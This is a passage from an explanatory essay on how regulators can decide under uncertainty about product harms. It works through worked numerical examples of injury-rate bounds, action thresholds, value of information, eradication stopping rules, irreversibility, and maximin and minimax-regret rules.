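Researchers call the last assumption "missing at random", and Manski considers it rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. Injured users might be hard to trace because they have died or moved in with relatives, or healthy users might be more likely to ignore the regulator's letters. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" states that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

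Another way to narrow the range is to assume that different groups have the same injury rate. Suppose that the 1,000 users came from two clinics. The first had 400 users, traced 380 and found 3 injuries, so its injury rate is between 0.75% and 5.75%. The second had 600, traced 520 and found 6 injuries, so its rate is between 1.0% and 14.3%. If both clinics have the same rate, it must be between 1.0%, the second clinic's lower limit, and 5.75%, the first clinic's upper limit. The regulator would need a reason to think that the two clinics' users run the same risk.

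Critics usually object that such ranges are too wide to be useful. Manski mentions that the statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a similar calculation in 1954, later came to agree. The objection is fair for rare harms, because a regulator would have to trace all but 1 in 10,000 users to bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000 without any assumptions. The limits are almost worthless for spontaneous reports. If there are twelve confirmed injuries among 300,000 users and no follow-up of the rest, the rate could be anywhere from 0.004% to 100%.

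Manski replies that researchers should admit how little they can conclude, and that a policymaker can still choose sensibly within a wide range, for instance by using minimax regret. The calculation is most useful for fairly common injuries in closely followed groups. For rare injuries, it mainly shows that a confident estimate depends almost entirely on its assumptions.

### Reports that are not injuries

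We have assumed so far that every report describes a real injury caused by the product, but actual reports may not. The FDA does not validate reports before adding them to its database. *Evaluation of link between COVID-19 adjacent spike in hydroxychloroquine use* quotes a description of such a report as "a story, sometimes only a rumor", although many such reports together can reflect something real.

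News coverage of generic venlafaxine in New Zealand shows how raw counts of reports can mislead. On 26 September 2018, One News said that over 200 people had reported bad reactions to the generic, some of them life-threatening. A general practitioner interviewed for the item linked the side effects to the drug. But the programme had already covered the story on 2 September, and that broadcast had probably prompted many of the reports. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the coverage mentioned, rose from fewer than one a month before any publicity to 24 a month.

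France had a larger episode in 2017, after the manufacturer changed the inactive ingredients in the thyroid drug Levothyrox amid heavy media coverage. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, French patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects from the drug that year, 42% of the total for all drugs. Researchers found no pharmacological explanation. The patients may well have felt ill, but dividing their reports by a 6% reporting rate would give an estimate of more than 500,000 drug reactions.

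Vaccine reports are especially easy to misuse because VAERS accepts them from anyone, and when millions of people receive a vaccine, some will fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence. A critic might treat every report as an injury caused by the vaccine, and then multiply the total by 100 because fewer than 1% of rashes are reported. For anaphylaxis, VAERS captures 13–76% of cases, so that multiplier would be 13 to 76 times too large even if the vaccine had caused every reported case.

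The estimate for the hypothetical product can go wrong in the same way if the injury also has other causes. Suppose the illness strikes 1 person in 5,000 every year regardless of the product. Among 300,000 users, 60 would fall ill anyway, and if doctors reported a fifth of those cases, the regulator would receive 12 reports about a harmless product. Dividing by 6% would give an estimate of 200 injuries.

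Checking each report can remove some cases that the product did not cause. *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions* lists what assessors look at, including the timing, other possible causes, and whether the symptoms stopped when the patient stopped the drug and returned when they took it again. For an illness that looks the same whatever caused it, the regulator also needs to know how many users fell ill and how many would have done so without the product. If about 60 of 300,000 users would have fallen ill anyway, a full count of 60 cases would give no sign that the product had injured anyone. If the count were 260, the product would probably be responsible for about 200 of them.

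## Choosing between acting, waiting and looking harder

A regulator who has estimated the probability of harm still has to decide what to do. After a year in which monitoring detected no harm, the hypothetical product had a 1.8% probability of being harmful if the monitoring was certain to work, and 3.6% if there was a 20% chance that it could not detect the injury. Whether either figure justifies a restriction depends on how much harm the restriction would prevent and what burdens it would impose.

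### The action threshold

Suppose that restricting the product would cost 2 and, if the product is harmful, would prevent a loss of 100. The unit doesn't matter as long as it is the same for both, and for now both figures stay the same whenever the regulator decides. If p is the probability of harm, leaving the product alone has an expected loss of 100p, while restricting it costs 2 whether or not it is harmful. Restricting is therefore better when 100p is greater than 2, or in general when:

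p > cost of the measure / loss it would prevent

The right-hand side is the action threshold, here 2%.

| State of the monitoring | Probability of harm | Expected loss if left alone | Cost of restricting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly works, one silent year | 1.8% | 1.8 | 2 | Wait |
| 20% chance of blindness, one silent year | 3.6% | 3.6 | 2 | Restrict |
| 20% chance of blindness, endless silence | 2.2% | 2.2 | 2 | Restrict |

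Two regulators who have both detected no harm after one year should make opposite decisions if they trust their monitoring to different degrees. In the last row, the probability of harm has reached the floor calculated earlier. Since the floor is above the threshold, going longer without detecting harm can never justify leaving the product alone. Only better monitoring, or evidence that the existing monitoring works, could reverse the decision.

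That conclusion is fragile because the floor is only just above the threshold. If the chance of structural blindness were 15% instead of 20%, two years without a detection would lower the probability of harm to 1.9%, and the regulator could leave the product alone. The decision changes at about 18%, and nobody can estimate the chance of blindness that precisely. But choosing the worse option this close to the threshold does little damage, since at a 2.2% probability of harm it raises the expected loss by only about 0.2.

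A promise to put more weight on unseen harm can also be stated as a lower threshold. A regulator who counts each unit of harm double has a threshold of 1%, and the factor of ten that HSE uses for high risks to the public would lower it to 0.2%. At a 1.8% probability of harm, any multiplier above 1.11 changes the decision from waiting to restricting. A partly effective restriction has a higher threshold, which would be 4% if it prevented half of the loss.

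### Lost benefits and substitute risks

A precautionary measure can harm people's health as well as cost companies money. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, complains that philosophers who write about regulatory error usually treat overregulation as a burden on industry alone, and underregulation as damage to health and the environment. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from unsafe drugs, but it also delays drugs that some patients urgently need. A ban on a carcinogenic food additive may lead people to eat something that doesn't cause cancer but is more dangerous in other ways. MacGillivray adds that estimates of compliance costs are routinely too high and that restrictions often have side benefits, so considering all of a measure's effects will not always weaken the case for it.

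Suppose the restriction also deprives users of benefits worth 1, and they switch to a substitute with a 1% probability of causing an equally large loss. That adds 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 2 to the original cost, which raises the threshold to 4%. Since 3.6% is below this threshold, the regulator should now leave the product alone.

A restriction is especially hard to justify when nobody has monitored the substitute. If the substitute is a close relative of the original product, the regulator might give it the same 10% prior probability of harm, and so the same expected loss of 10. The restriction then costs 12, even ignoring lost benefits, and is worth imposing only if the original's probability of harm is above 12%. That probability was only 10% even before the year without recorded injuries. Neither product has any recorded injuries, but only the original has been on sale for a year in which injuries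 might well have come to light.

### What better information is worth

The regulator can also look harder before deciding. No new information can be worth more than a perfect, immediate test. At a 3.6% probability of harm, the best choice without a test is to restrict the product, for a loss of 2. With a perfect test, the regulator would restrict only a harmful product, so the expected loss would be 0.0356 × 2, or about 0.07, and the test is worth about 1.93. At 1.8%, where the regulator would otherwise wait and expect to lose 1.80, the test is worth 1.77.

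A perfect test that costs 1.5 is the best choice if the probability of harm is between 1.5% and 25%. Below that range, the regulator should leave the product alone, and above it, restrict the product without testing. Lowering the test's price to 0.5 widens the range to between 0.5% and 75%.

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, gives a similar three-way rule for regulating artificial intelligence. Under this rule, regulators would block a technology, allow it, or wait and monitor it, depending on the ratio between the expected losses from wrongly blocking it and from wrongly allowing it. Kaivanto recommends regulatory sandboxes, which are trials of limited length and scale, to keep that ratio in the middle range while regulators and companies learn more.

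Real tests miss some harms, and information has value only if it could change the decision. Consider a test that never gives a false alarm but detects only 30% of harmful products. If the probability of harm is 1.8%, the test is worth 0.53, because a positive result would lead the regulator to restrict a product that would otherwise have stayed on sale. If the probability is 3.6%, the same test is worthless. The regulator would restrict the product after either result, because even a negative one would lower the probability only to 2.5%, which is still above the threshold. To have any value in this second case, the test would have to detect at least 45% of harmful products. If it detected 80%, it would be worth 1.23.

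If there is a 20% chance that monitoring cannot detect the harm, waiting for more reports is worthless, because the decision would be the same whether or not one arrived.

An audit of the monitoring could change the decision. Suppose it would establish for certain whether the system can detect the injury. If the system can't, the probability of harm would go back to 10%. If it can, the probability after one silent year would be 1.8%, so close to the threshold that the regulator would gain little by leaving the product alone. The audit is then worth only 0.15. After three silent years it is worth 1.53, about ten times as much, because the probability of harm would fall to 0.05% if the system worked. More silence therefore makes the audit more valuable to this regulator, even though it can't settle the decision by itself.

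### When to stop looking for an invasive species

Ecologists have turned this reasoning into a rule for when to stop looking. When a programme to eradicate an invasive plant or animal stops finding any, its managers can keep surveying, which may waste money, or declare success, which may let the species recover and spread. They can never be sure that it has gone, because surveys miss individuals and seeds survive in the soil. *Optimal eradication* (Regan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2006) found that managers commonly declared success ad hoc or at an arbitrary level of confidence. The paper proposed stopping when the expected costs of further surveys outweigh the expected benefits.

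Suppose that there is a 50% chance that the species is still present. Each survey costs 1 and has a 50% chance of finding the species if it is there. If the managers stop too early, the species escapes and does damage worth 100. After n silent surveys, the probability that it is still present is 1 / (1 + 2^n), so:

net expected cost of stopping = n + 100 / (1 + 2^n)

| Silent surveys | Probability that the species is still present | Net expected cost |
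|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0 |
| 4 | 5.9% | 9.9 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 8.0 |
| 6 | 1.5% | 7.5 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 7.8 |

The managers should stop after six surveys that find nothing, as the action threshold also implies. A survey costs 1 and, if the species is present, has a 50% chance of preventing a loss of 100, so another survey is worthwhile only if the probability of presence is above 2%. That probability is still above 2% after five such surveys and falls below it after the sixth.

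If there is also a 10% chance that the survey method cannot find the remaining individuals at all, perhaps because they avoid traps, the managers should still give up on this method after six surveys. But the probability that the species is present is then 10% instead of 1.5%. That leaves an expected loss of 10, so they should try a different method before declaring success.

Regan and colleagues found that a simple rule of thumb came close to the exact optimum. They judged that managers of one campaign against the weed *Helenium amarum* had been precautionary in choosing when to stop.

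Rout, Kirkwood and colleagues (2014), in *When to declare successful eradication of an invasive predator*, applied the rule to foxes on Phillip Island, off the coast of Victoria, Australia. The island once had ten colonies of little penguins, and foxes were the main reason that only one remained. They estimated that about 11 foxes were left in June 2012. Control cost A$160,000 a year, and they put the cost of stopping too early at A$960,000, the price of repeating six years' work. On these figures, the best time to declare eradication was after three years without a detection, when the probability of eradication would be only 69%. That probability would take nine years without a detection to pass 95%. Waiting that long could be right if stopping too early cost 100 times the annual budget.

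Accepting a 69% chance of success looks reckless. It follows from the assumption that a mistake would cost only as much as starting again. That assumption leaves out the penguins and the almost 500,000 people a year who pay to watch them. The true chance may also be lower than 69%, because a single surviving fox counts as success in the model and because, as Rout and colleagues point out, years of trapping and baiting would leave the wariest animals behind.

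Park staff began using remote cameras and detection dogs, which were more likely to find foxes. According to the University of Melbourne, staff detected the last fox in August 2015 and declared success in October 2017, but foxes have turned up since. Phillip Island Nature Parks' *Two month long search leads to fox caught on Phillip Island* describes one whose route to the island was unknown. A local report, PISRA's *Island again fox free after May sightings*, describes another that staff trapped within three weeks of the first sightings. Because monitoring continued after the declaration, these foxes probably did far less damage than the model's A$960,000 implies.

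Later versions of the rule address its weakest input, the probability that the species is still present. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* estimates this probability from the pattern of past sightings, because detection rates are often hard to estimate. *Robust decisions for declaring eradication of invasive species* allows for error in the probability and concludes that managers should carry out at least as many surveys as the number that minimises expected cost. Some programmes now plan from the start for a long period of monitoring without sightings. On Kangaroo Island in South Australia, hunters removed the last three of 878 feral pigs in March 2024. A two-year "proof of freedom" phase with more than 350 cameras followed, according to *Kangaroo Island declared feral pig free*, from the state's primary industries department (PIRSA).

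### Keeping options open

A regulator can often decide now and revise the decision when better evidence arrives, so the best choice now depends on what the regulator will still be able to undo. Economists have studied this problem since 1974, when Arrow and Fisher published *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry published *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring road that would destroy public forest around Paris. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make too many irreversible decisions, even if they are indifferent to risk, because the averages leave out the value of being able to choose after learning more. Economists call this quasi-option value.

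The same reasoning can move the regulator's threshold a long way. Suppose a study will settle in a year whether the product is harmful. Spread over ten years, the earlier figures come to 0.2 units a year for the cost of the restriction and 10 units a year for the damage from a harmful product. If the regulator can lift the restriction at any time, restricting the product until the study is finished costs 0.2 and prevents an expected loss of 10p, so in this case the threshold is still 2%.

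But suppose that one more year of sales would make the full loss of 100 unavoidable, perhaps because the product releases a chemical that nobody can recover. Waiting for the study then has an expected cost of 100p. Restricting first costs 0.2, plus another 1.8 if the study finds harm, for an expected cost of 0.2 + 1.8p. The threshold falls to 0.2%.

The threshold rises to 17% if the damage builds up gradually but the restriction's full cost of 2 is spent at the start and can't be recovered, for example on a new factory. Restricting now costs 2, even if the study then clears the product. Waiting costs 12p, because a harmful product would do 10 units of damage during the year and the regulator would then pay the 2.

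| | Lifting the restriction saves its remaining cost | The whole cost is sunk at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Damage builds up year by year | 2% | 17% |
| One year of sales makes all the damage unavoidable | 0.2% | 2% |

The regulator should restrict the product immediately even at 1.8% if only the damage is irreversible, but should wait for the study even at 3.6% if only the cost is irreversible.

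Both shifts depend on the study, and without one the threshold is 2% in every cell. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, makes the general point that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. A regulator therefore has no reason to postpone a measure to collect more null results from a monitoring system that cannot detect the harm.

Advocates of precaution tend to stress irreversible damage, but costs are often irreversible too. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) observes that companies cannot recover most of what they invest, which gives them a reason to wait for information. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* applies this reasoning to regulation, since governments rarely repeal rules. A restriction described as temporary but unlikely to be lifted belongs in the table's right-hand column,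 though an expiry date might move it to the left-hand one.

These examples involve all-or-nothing choices. When the regulator can choose how much to restrict, the prospect of learning may favour either more or less restraint now. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models a product that people consume in two periods and that may turn out to be toxic, with damage proportional to their total consumption. If research results will arrive before the second period, people have a reason to postpone cutting their consumption until they know whether they need to. Gollier and colleagues call this "learn then act". But people who plan to adjust their later consumption to the findings also face a larger risk in the second period, and they may want to consume less now to prepare for it ("act then learn").

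Which effect is stronger depends on v, where v(x) is the value people attach to consumption x. Absolute risk aversion, −v″/v′, measures how much they dislike risk. Prudence, −v‴/v″, measures how strongly a future risk makes them save. In this model, the prospect of learning justifies earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. In the common case where v′ = x^−γ, risk aversion is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, so the condition is that γ is less than 1. If γ is greater than 1, the prospect of learning is a reason to do less now. Because more risk-averse people have a higher γ, this result is a problem for anyone who bases precaution on dislike of risk. Gollier and colleagues describe their conditions as "quite restrictive but plausible".

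Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) think in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that learning favours flexibility more often than this. They argue that the condition on prudence is sufficient but not necessary, because the earlier theorem it relies on gives only a sufficient condition. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds that the irreversibility effect holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more options open, but fails if people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. In standard models, such reluctant people have a high γ, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

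Even when precautions are worthwhile, people may not take them. In *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, Gollier and Treich (2003) explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge from a competitive economy or where pollution is global.

### Whether the costs of error should set the standard of evidence

In the calculations above, scientists estimate the probability of harm and policymakers compare it with the costs. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner challenged this division of labour with the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never completely settles a scientific question, so a scientist who accepts or rejects a hypothesis may be wrong. Rudner concluded that the standard of evidence should depend on how bad the error would be. If missing a poison would be much worse than a false alarm, a toxicologist should need less evidence to call a chemical toxic than to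 call it safe. Heather Douglas later extended the argument to choices that scientists make before they reach a conclusion, such as which model to use or how to classify ambiguous data.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. MacGillivray defends a version of this view and adds that scientists often cannot know what consequences an error would have. Overestimating the risk of a flood, for example, has different consequences if a town improves its evacuation plan than if it relocates. Other people may also use the estimate for decisions the scientists never foresaw. MacGillivray also questions scientists' authority to decide which social consequences matter most, and thinks they should aim only for accuracy, show how their results change under different models and assumptions,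 and leave value judgments to an explicit decision analysis.

In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) reply that a stated probability is also a claim that may be wrong. Before stating it, the analyst has to decide how many sources of error to consider and how precise to be. Running several models doesn't remove the problem, because somebody has to choose which models to run and how many. As for authority, they argue that scientists need not use their own values and can take them from elected officials, a regulator's legal mandate or the people affected.

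The analyst has to choose the 20% chance of structural blindness without data to determine it, and the long-run decision about the product changes at about 18%. An analyst more worried about missed harms might choose 20%, while one more worried about false alarms might choose 15%, and either would in effect have made the regulator's decision. MacGillivray's remedy solves much of this problem. The analyst can report that if monitoring keeps finding nothing, this will eventually justify leaving the product alone only if the chance of blindness is below about 18%. The regulator can then judge whether the chance is more likely to be above or below that figure.

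Someone still has to decide whether the model should account for harms that monitoring cannot detect, and Hicks and colleagues seem right that no formal method can make that choice. This is a reason to disclose the choice but a poor reason to adjust the model's estimate, because the regulator may already have lowered the threshold for action to allow for the same harms, and the adjustment would then count them twice.

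MacGillivray accepts that using formal methods to pick a single best policy is "an act of faith rather than of science" when people understand a system so poorly that their models leave out important parts of it. For such cases, MacGillivray suggests considering rules that do not need probabilities, such as preparing for the worst case or limiting the worst regret.

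## Deciding when no credible probability can be given

So far the regulator has compared a probability of harm with an action threshold of 2%. That probability depends on a 10% prior and a 20% chance of structural blindness, and a company or a critic could reasonably reject both. Some decision rules need only a range of probabilities. Others need only a list of possible outcomes, though the regulator's problem is harder if that list may be incomplete.

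### Preparing for the worst case

Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. Leaving the hypothetical product alone loses 100 if it is harmful and nothing if it is harmless, while restricting it loses 2 either way. The worst cases are losses of 100 and 2, so a regulator using maximin restricts the product.

The same regulator would restrict it even if the restriction caused a loss of 99. A monitoring record that shows no harm makes no difference, because it never reduces the probability of harm to exactly zero. But if users might switch to a substitute that could be just as harmful, the worst case after a restriction is a loss of 102, and the regulator should not restrict the product. This holds even if the substitute has only a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful.

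Few people defend maximin as a general rule. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), limits it to cases that meet conditions adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice:

- The decision maker has no reliable information about probabilities, or has good reason to discount it heavily.
- The decision maker cares relatively little about doing better than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
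- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The hypothetical product probably fails Gardiner's test. The regulator knows something about the probabilities, though not enough to satisfy everyone. The second condition might hold for a scented candle, but not for a medicine that patients need. About 30 injuries a year is a serious harm, yet regulators tolerate similar numbers from many products. Gardiner's conditions fit better where a cheap measure would guard against a disaster.

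*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that this principle captures our intuitions about the central cases. It argues that a few precautionary practices from navigation capture them better, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong.

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes giving bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases precaution on aversion to risk rather than to unknown probabilities, and aversion to risk can make sense even when the probabilities are known. One simple way to add the extra weight is to square the probability of escaping the worst outcome. At a 1.8% probability of harm, squaring reduces the 98.2% chance of escape to 96.4%, so leaving the product alone counts as a loss of 3.6 instead of 1.8. The action threshold falls to about 1%, as it would if the regulator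 counted each unit of harm twice.

### Limiting the worst regret

Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available to someone who knew the truth. When nothing is known about the probabilities, a regulator using minimax regret chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If restricting the product costs 2 and the harm would cause a loss of 100, restricting it could cause a regret of 2 and leaving it alone could cause a regret of 98, so the regulator restricts it. The cost of the restriction matters more under this rule than under maximin. If that cost were 60, a maximin regulator would still restrict the product, but a minimax-regret regulator would not, because restricting it could cause a regret of 60 and leaving it alone could cause a regret of only 40.

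The rule becomes more useful when the regulator can put limits on the probability of harm. Suppose it lies somewhere between a lowest and a highest value, with no view about where. Leaving the product alone is most regrettable if the highest value is correct, and restricting it is most regrettable if the lowest is:

worst regret from leaving it alone = 100 × highest − 2

worst regret from restricting it = 2 − 100 × lowest

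The regulator should restrict the product when the first number is larger, which happens when:

(lowest + highest) / 2 > 2%

The regulator acts when the midpoint of the range is above the action threshold. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, give the same rule for a doctor who knows only a range for the probability of illness and must choose between watching a patient and treating aggressively.

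| Probability of harm | Midpoint | Worst regret if left alone | Worst regret if restricted | Minimax regret | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10% | 5% | 8 | 2 | Restrict | Restrict |
| 0 to 3.6% | 1.8% | 1.6 | 2 | Wait | Restrict |
| 1.8% to 3.6% | 2.7% | 1.6 | 0.2 | Restrict | Restrict |

The last column applies maximin to expected losses, so the regulator acts whenever the highest probability in the range is above 2%.

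Each range corresponds to a view about the evidence after a year in which monitoring detected nothing. The first applies to a regulator who accepts any prior up to 10% and has no idea whether the system can detect the injury. The second also allows any prior up to 10%, but puts the chance of structural blindness at no more than 20%. The third keeps the 20% limit but fixes the prior at 10%. Evidence that the monitoring probably works therefore moves a minimax-regret regulator from restricting to waiting only if the regulator also accepts priors below 10%.

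When the range starts at zero, the rule amounts to acting if the highest credible probability is more than twice the threshold. The decision then depends heavily on one number, which critics of the product have an incentive to push up. Moving the top of the second range from 3.6% to 4.1% would reverse the decision.

Dominitz and Manski suggest softening this cut-off by giving each possibility a "degree of membership" from 0 to 1, which measures how far it belongs among the possibilities worth taking seriously. Unlike probabilities, these weights need not add up to 1. The regulator multiplies each regret by its weight before looking for the largest. Suppose probabilities up to 3.6% get full weight and those from there to 10% get a weight of 0.2. The largest weighted regret from leaving the product alone is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and the regulator waits. If the weight on the higher range were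 above 0.25, the regulator would restrict the product.

It isn't clear how anyone should choose between a weight of 0.2 and one of 0.3. Dominitz and Manski leave the weights to the decision maker's judgement and hope for research on whether people find them useful. The weights also do not work with maximin. If every outcome has a positive value, giving a possibility zero weight makes its outcome worth zero, the worst of all, so the choice would depend on a possibility that the regulator has dismissed.

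If the regulator can restrict the product for only some users, a partial restriction has a smaller worst regret than a full restriction or none. With a range of 0 to 10%, restricting it for 80% of users lowers the worst regret from 2 to 1.6. With a range of 0 to 3.6%, restricting it for 44% lowers the worst regret from 1.6 to 0.9. A partial restriction would also let the regulator compare the two groups, although it may be hard to explain to the people left exposed.

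A regulator with no prior can still learn from monitoring by choosing a policy before the results arrive. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this approach, which judges a policy by its average result in each possible state of the world. Suppose the policy is to leave the product alone if a year of monitoring detects no harm, and to restrict it otherwise. If the product is harmless, the policy's regret is zero. If it is harmful, there is a 16.5% chance that monitoring detects nothing, so the average regret is 0.165 × 98, or about 16. Restricting the product regardless of the results has a worst regret of 2, so one year without a detection is not enough to justify leaving the product alone.

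If we ignore damage during the wait, requiring two silent years gives a worst regret of 2.7, and requiring three gives 0.4. The regulator can therefore rely on silence once surveillance sensitivity is above about 98%. But if the system might be structurally blind, no number of silent years is enough, because a harmful product would pass every time and the worst regret would be 98. Bayesians object to this whole approach because they see no reason to judge a policy by results that might have arrived but didn't, if the regulator can wait for the data.

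### Expecting harms that nobody has listed

All these calculations concern one suspected injury. The product might also do harm that nobody has thought of, and a regulator cannot assign that harm a probability in the usual way because doing so requires a description of it. Decision theorists sometimes add a catch-all to the list of possible states, which the economist Mark Machina labelled "none of the above".

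In *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (a 2012 working paper, published as a journal article in 2013), Grant and Quiggin argue that experience can justify expecting unforeseen harms. A regulator who keeps discovering new kinds of harm can see that earlier lists of harms were incomplete. If every earlier list was incomplete, induction supports believing that today's list is too. The same reasoning can justify believing that the list is complete for a familiar activity whose consequences have held no surprises for a long time.

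One argument for precaution is that an analysis covering only known risks is biased when one option is less familiar than another. If most surprises are unpleasant, the analysis understates the harm from the less familiar option. On this view, precaution is a rule of thumb for correcting that bias.

Their model concerns a regulator deciding whether to approve a project. In an invented example, the project would bring a benefit of 10. The regulator knows of a hazard with a 10% chance of causing damage of 20, and so expects a net gain of 8. But there is a 40% chance that the hazard is of a kind nobody has considered, which is equally likely to cause damage but would cause damage of 300. A study costing 1 would reveal which kind it is.

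| Policy | Net gain the regulator expects | True expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | 8 | −3.2 |
| Reject without a study | 0 | 0 |
| Study first, and reject if the study finds the worse hazard | 7 | 3.8 |

The study is the best policy, but it looks like a waste of 1 to the regulator because it can find nothing on the list.

The second row is what Grant and Quiggin call the strong form of the precautionary principle, which excludes any option open to unpleasant surprises. The strong form does better than ignoring surprises only if the project would be a net loss when all hazards are counted. If the chance of the worse hazard were 10% instead of 40%, approving the project without a study would have a true expected gain of 5.2, and rejecting it would be a mistake. Because a regulator who pays for a study and then rejects the project ends up worse off than one who rejects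 it at once, the strong form rules out even the study, a result Grant and Quiggin call somewhat perverse.

Their modified form allows an option that is open to surprises if the regulator can add a fallback that limits the loss. Here the fallback is to study the project first, which can lose at most 1. They prove that the modified form does better than the strong form whenever an unpleasant surprise is less likely than not. With these numbers, the study is worthwhile unless the chance of the worse hazard exceeds seven in eight.

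An outside observer who knows about both hazards can see the true gains in the table, but the regulator cannot. The regulator therefore has to judge such rules by how well they worked in similar cases, which is hard if the new technology is unlike any before it.

The argument is more persuasive when a company proposes the project. Suppose the company would receive the benefit of 10 and other people would suffer any damage. If the regulator approves unstudied projects, the company makes 10 without a study and an average of 5 with one, so it prefers not to do the study. If the regulator rejects unstudied projects, the company makes nothing without a study and an average of 5 with one, so it pays for the study. Putting the burden of proof on the company therefore leads it to look for hazards the regulator could not have named.

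### Risks on every side

Sunstein objects that strong precaution forbids every option, but accepts in *The Paralyzing Principle* that it can work as a kind of regulatory insurance and draw attention to neglected problems. Grant and Quiggin answer in part that their principle applies only where there is a secure option, meaning one that isn't open to unpleasant surprises.

The regulator can avoid surprises by choosing a secure option when one is available. Suppose the product is a new dye. If users would go back to an old dye with well-understood effects, restricting the new one is secure. If they would switch to another new dye, no option is secure, and the strong form can rule out every choice. Precaution therefore avoids paralysis in the first case, but Sunstein's point holds in the second. Under this reply, the regulator must also find out what people would use instead, which a principle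 about the product alone would not require.

A secure option can still be costly, because Grant and Quiggin's security is only about surprises.

### When the residual state changes the decision

Dominitz and Manski put the comparison between a risky option and a safe one into a formula. Suppose the risky option is better on the known possibilities. The residual state has a weight, and the regulator assumes a minimum and a maximum for how much better the safe option would be in that state. When the regulator adds up the weighted results, the safe option wins if:

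weight of the residual state × minimum advantage of the safe option > known advantage of the risky option

The risky option wins if its known advantage is larger than the weight times the maximum. In between, the comparison gives no answer.

If the monitoring is certain to work, the hypothetical product has a 1.8% probability of harm after one year in which no harm is detected. Leaving the product alone is then better by 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 than restricting it. Suppose the known possibilities have a total weight of 1 and the residual state has a weight of 0.01.

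| Assumed advantage of restricting in the residual state | Multiplied by the weight | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 500 | 0.3 to 5 | Restrict |
| 0 to 500 | 0 to 5 | No answer |
| 0 to 15 | 0 to 0.15 | Leave alone |
| −500 to 500 | −5 to 5 | No answer |

The apparently strong argument for precaution in the first row follows almost entirely from assuming a minimum of 30. That means assuming that nothing off the list could favour leaving the product alone, and that every surprise will be moderately bad or worse. When surprises could favour either option, as in the last row, adding the residual state removes an answer the regulator previously had.

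Minimax regret favours the safe option more easily, because that option's maximum advantage in the residual state can be enough. With the earlier range of 0 to 3.6%, the worst regret was 1.6 for leaving the product alone and 2 for restricting it. If the residual advantage ranges from 0 to 500, with the same weight of 0.01, the worst regret for leaving the product alone rises to 5 and the other stays at 2, so the regulator should restrict the product. But if the residual advantage ranges from −500 to 500, both regrets are 5 and the options tie. Here too, the residual state favours precaution only if the regulator expects worse surprises from one option than from the other.

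Dominitz and Manski give climate policy as an example. If warming turns out worse than every existing model predicts, rapid cuts in emissions may be the safe option, and gradual cuts may leave us open to unpleasant surprises. That seems reasonable for many ways of cutting emissions, but other responses to warming could bring their own surprises. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, discuss solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. They think effects that no one has listed could make it much better or much worse than anyone now expects.

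Past decisions have led to both pleasant and unpleasant surprises. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, its leaders did not consider climate change. The familiar choice would have been to import coal, the usual fuel in Europe. Steele and Stefánsson point out that hydropower generally does much less damage to the climate, so the unpleasant surprise came from coal. In the 1920s Australians released a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. It worked, but other species imported to control pests in Australia had worse results.

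Unforeseen benefits are a serious objection to a general rule against anything unfamiliar. In the late 1960s, few people who saw two house-sized computers exchange data could have foreseen pocket computers with access to most human knowledge. A regulator who allowed for unforeseen harms but not unforeseen benefits would have undervalued the early networks.

The undiscovered effects of a product already on sale are more likely to be bad than the known ones. Its maker has every reason to look for benefits and advertise them, but may prefer not to look for harms, and monitoring may miss them. This is a reason to expect the undiscovered effects to be bad on average, but it doesn't show that all of them will be. The argument is weaker for a technology so new that nobody has worked out what to use it for.

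### Giving the unknown a rough probability

Steele and Stefánsson think that a regulator can treat possibilities it has not listed much like any others. They use the term "limited awareness" for a decision maker's failure to consider relevant possibilities, whether because science lacks the concepts or because the decision maker has forgotten something. People often know that their awareness is limited. For example, someone choosing between a film festival and an evening at home can allow for discovering an unknown genre at the festival without being able to describe it.

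One recommendation is to add a "subjective catch-all" to the list of possibilities. It stands for the contingencies that a particular decision maker suspects are missing, and the decision maker gives it a rough probability and value based on experience. For example, a policymaker might put a negative value on the unlisted effects of geoengineering because large technological changes have tended to disrupt natural and social systems. Listed possibilities can also be incomplete, as when "geoengineering causes severe smog" could be split into smog with no other changes and smog together with something nobody can yet specify.

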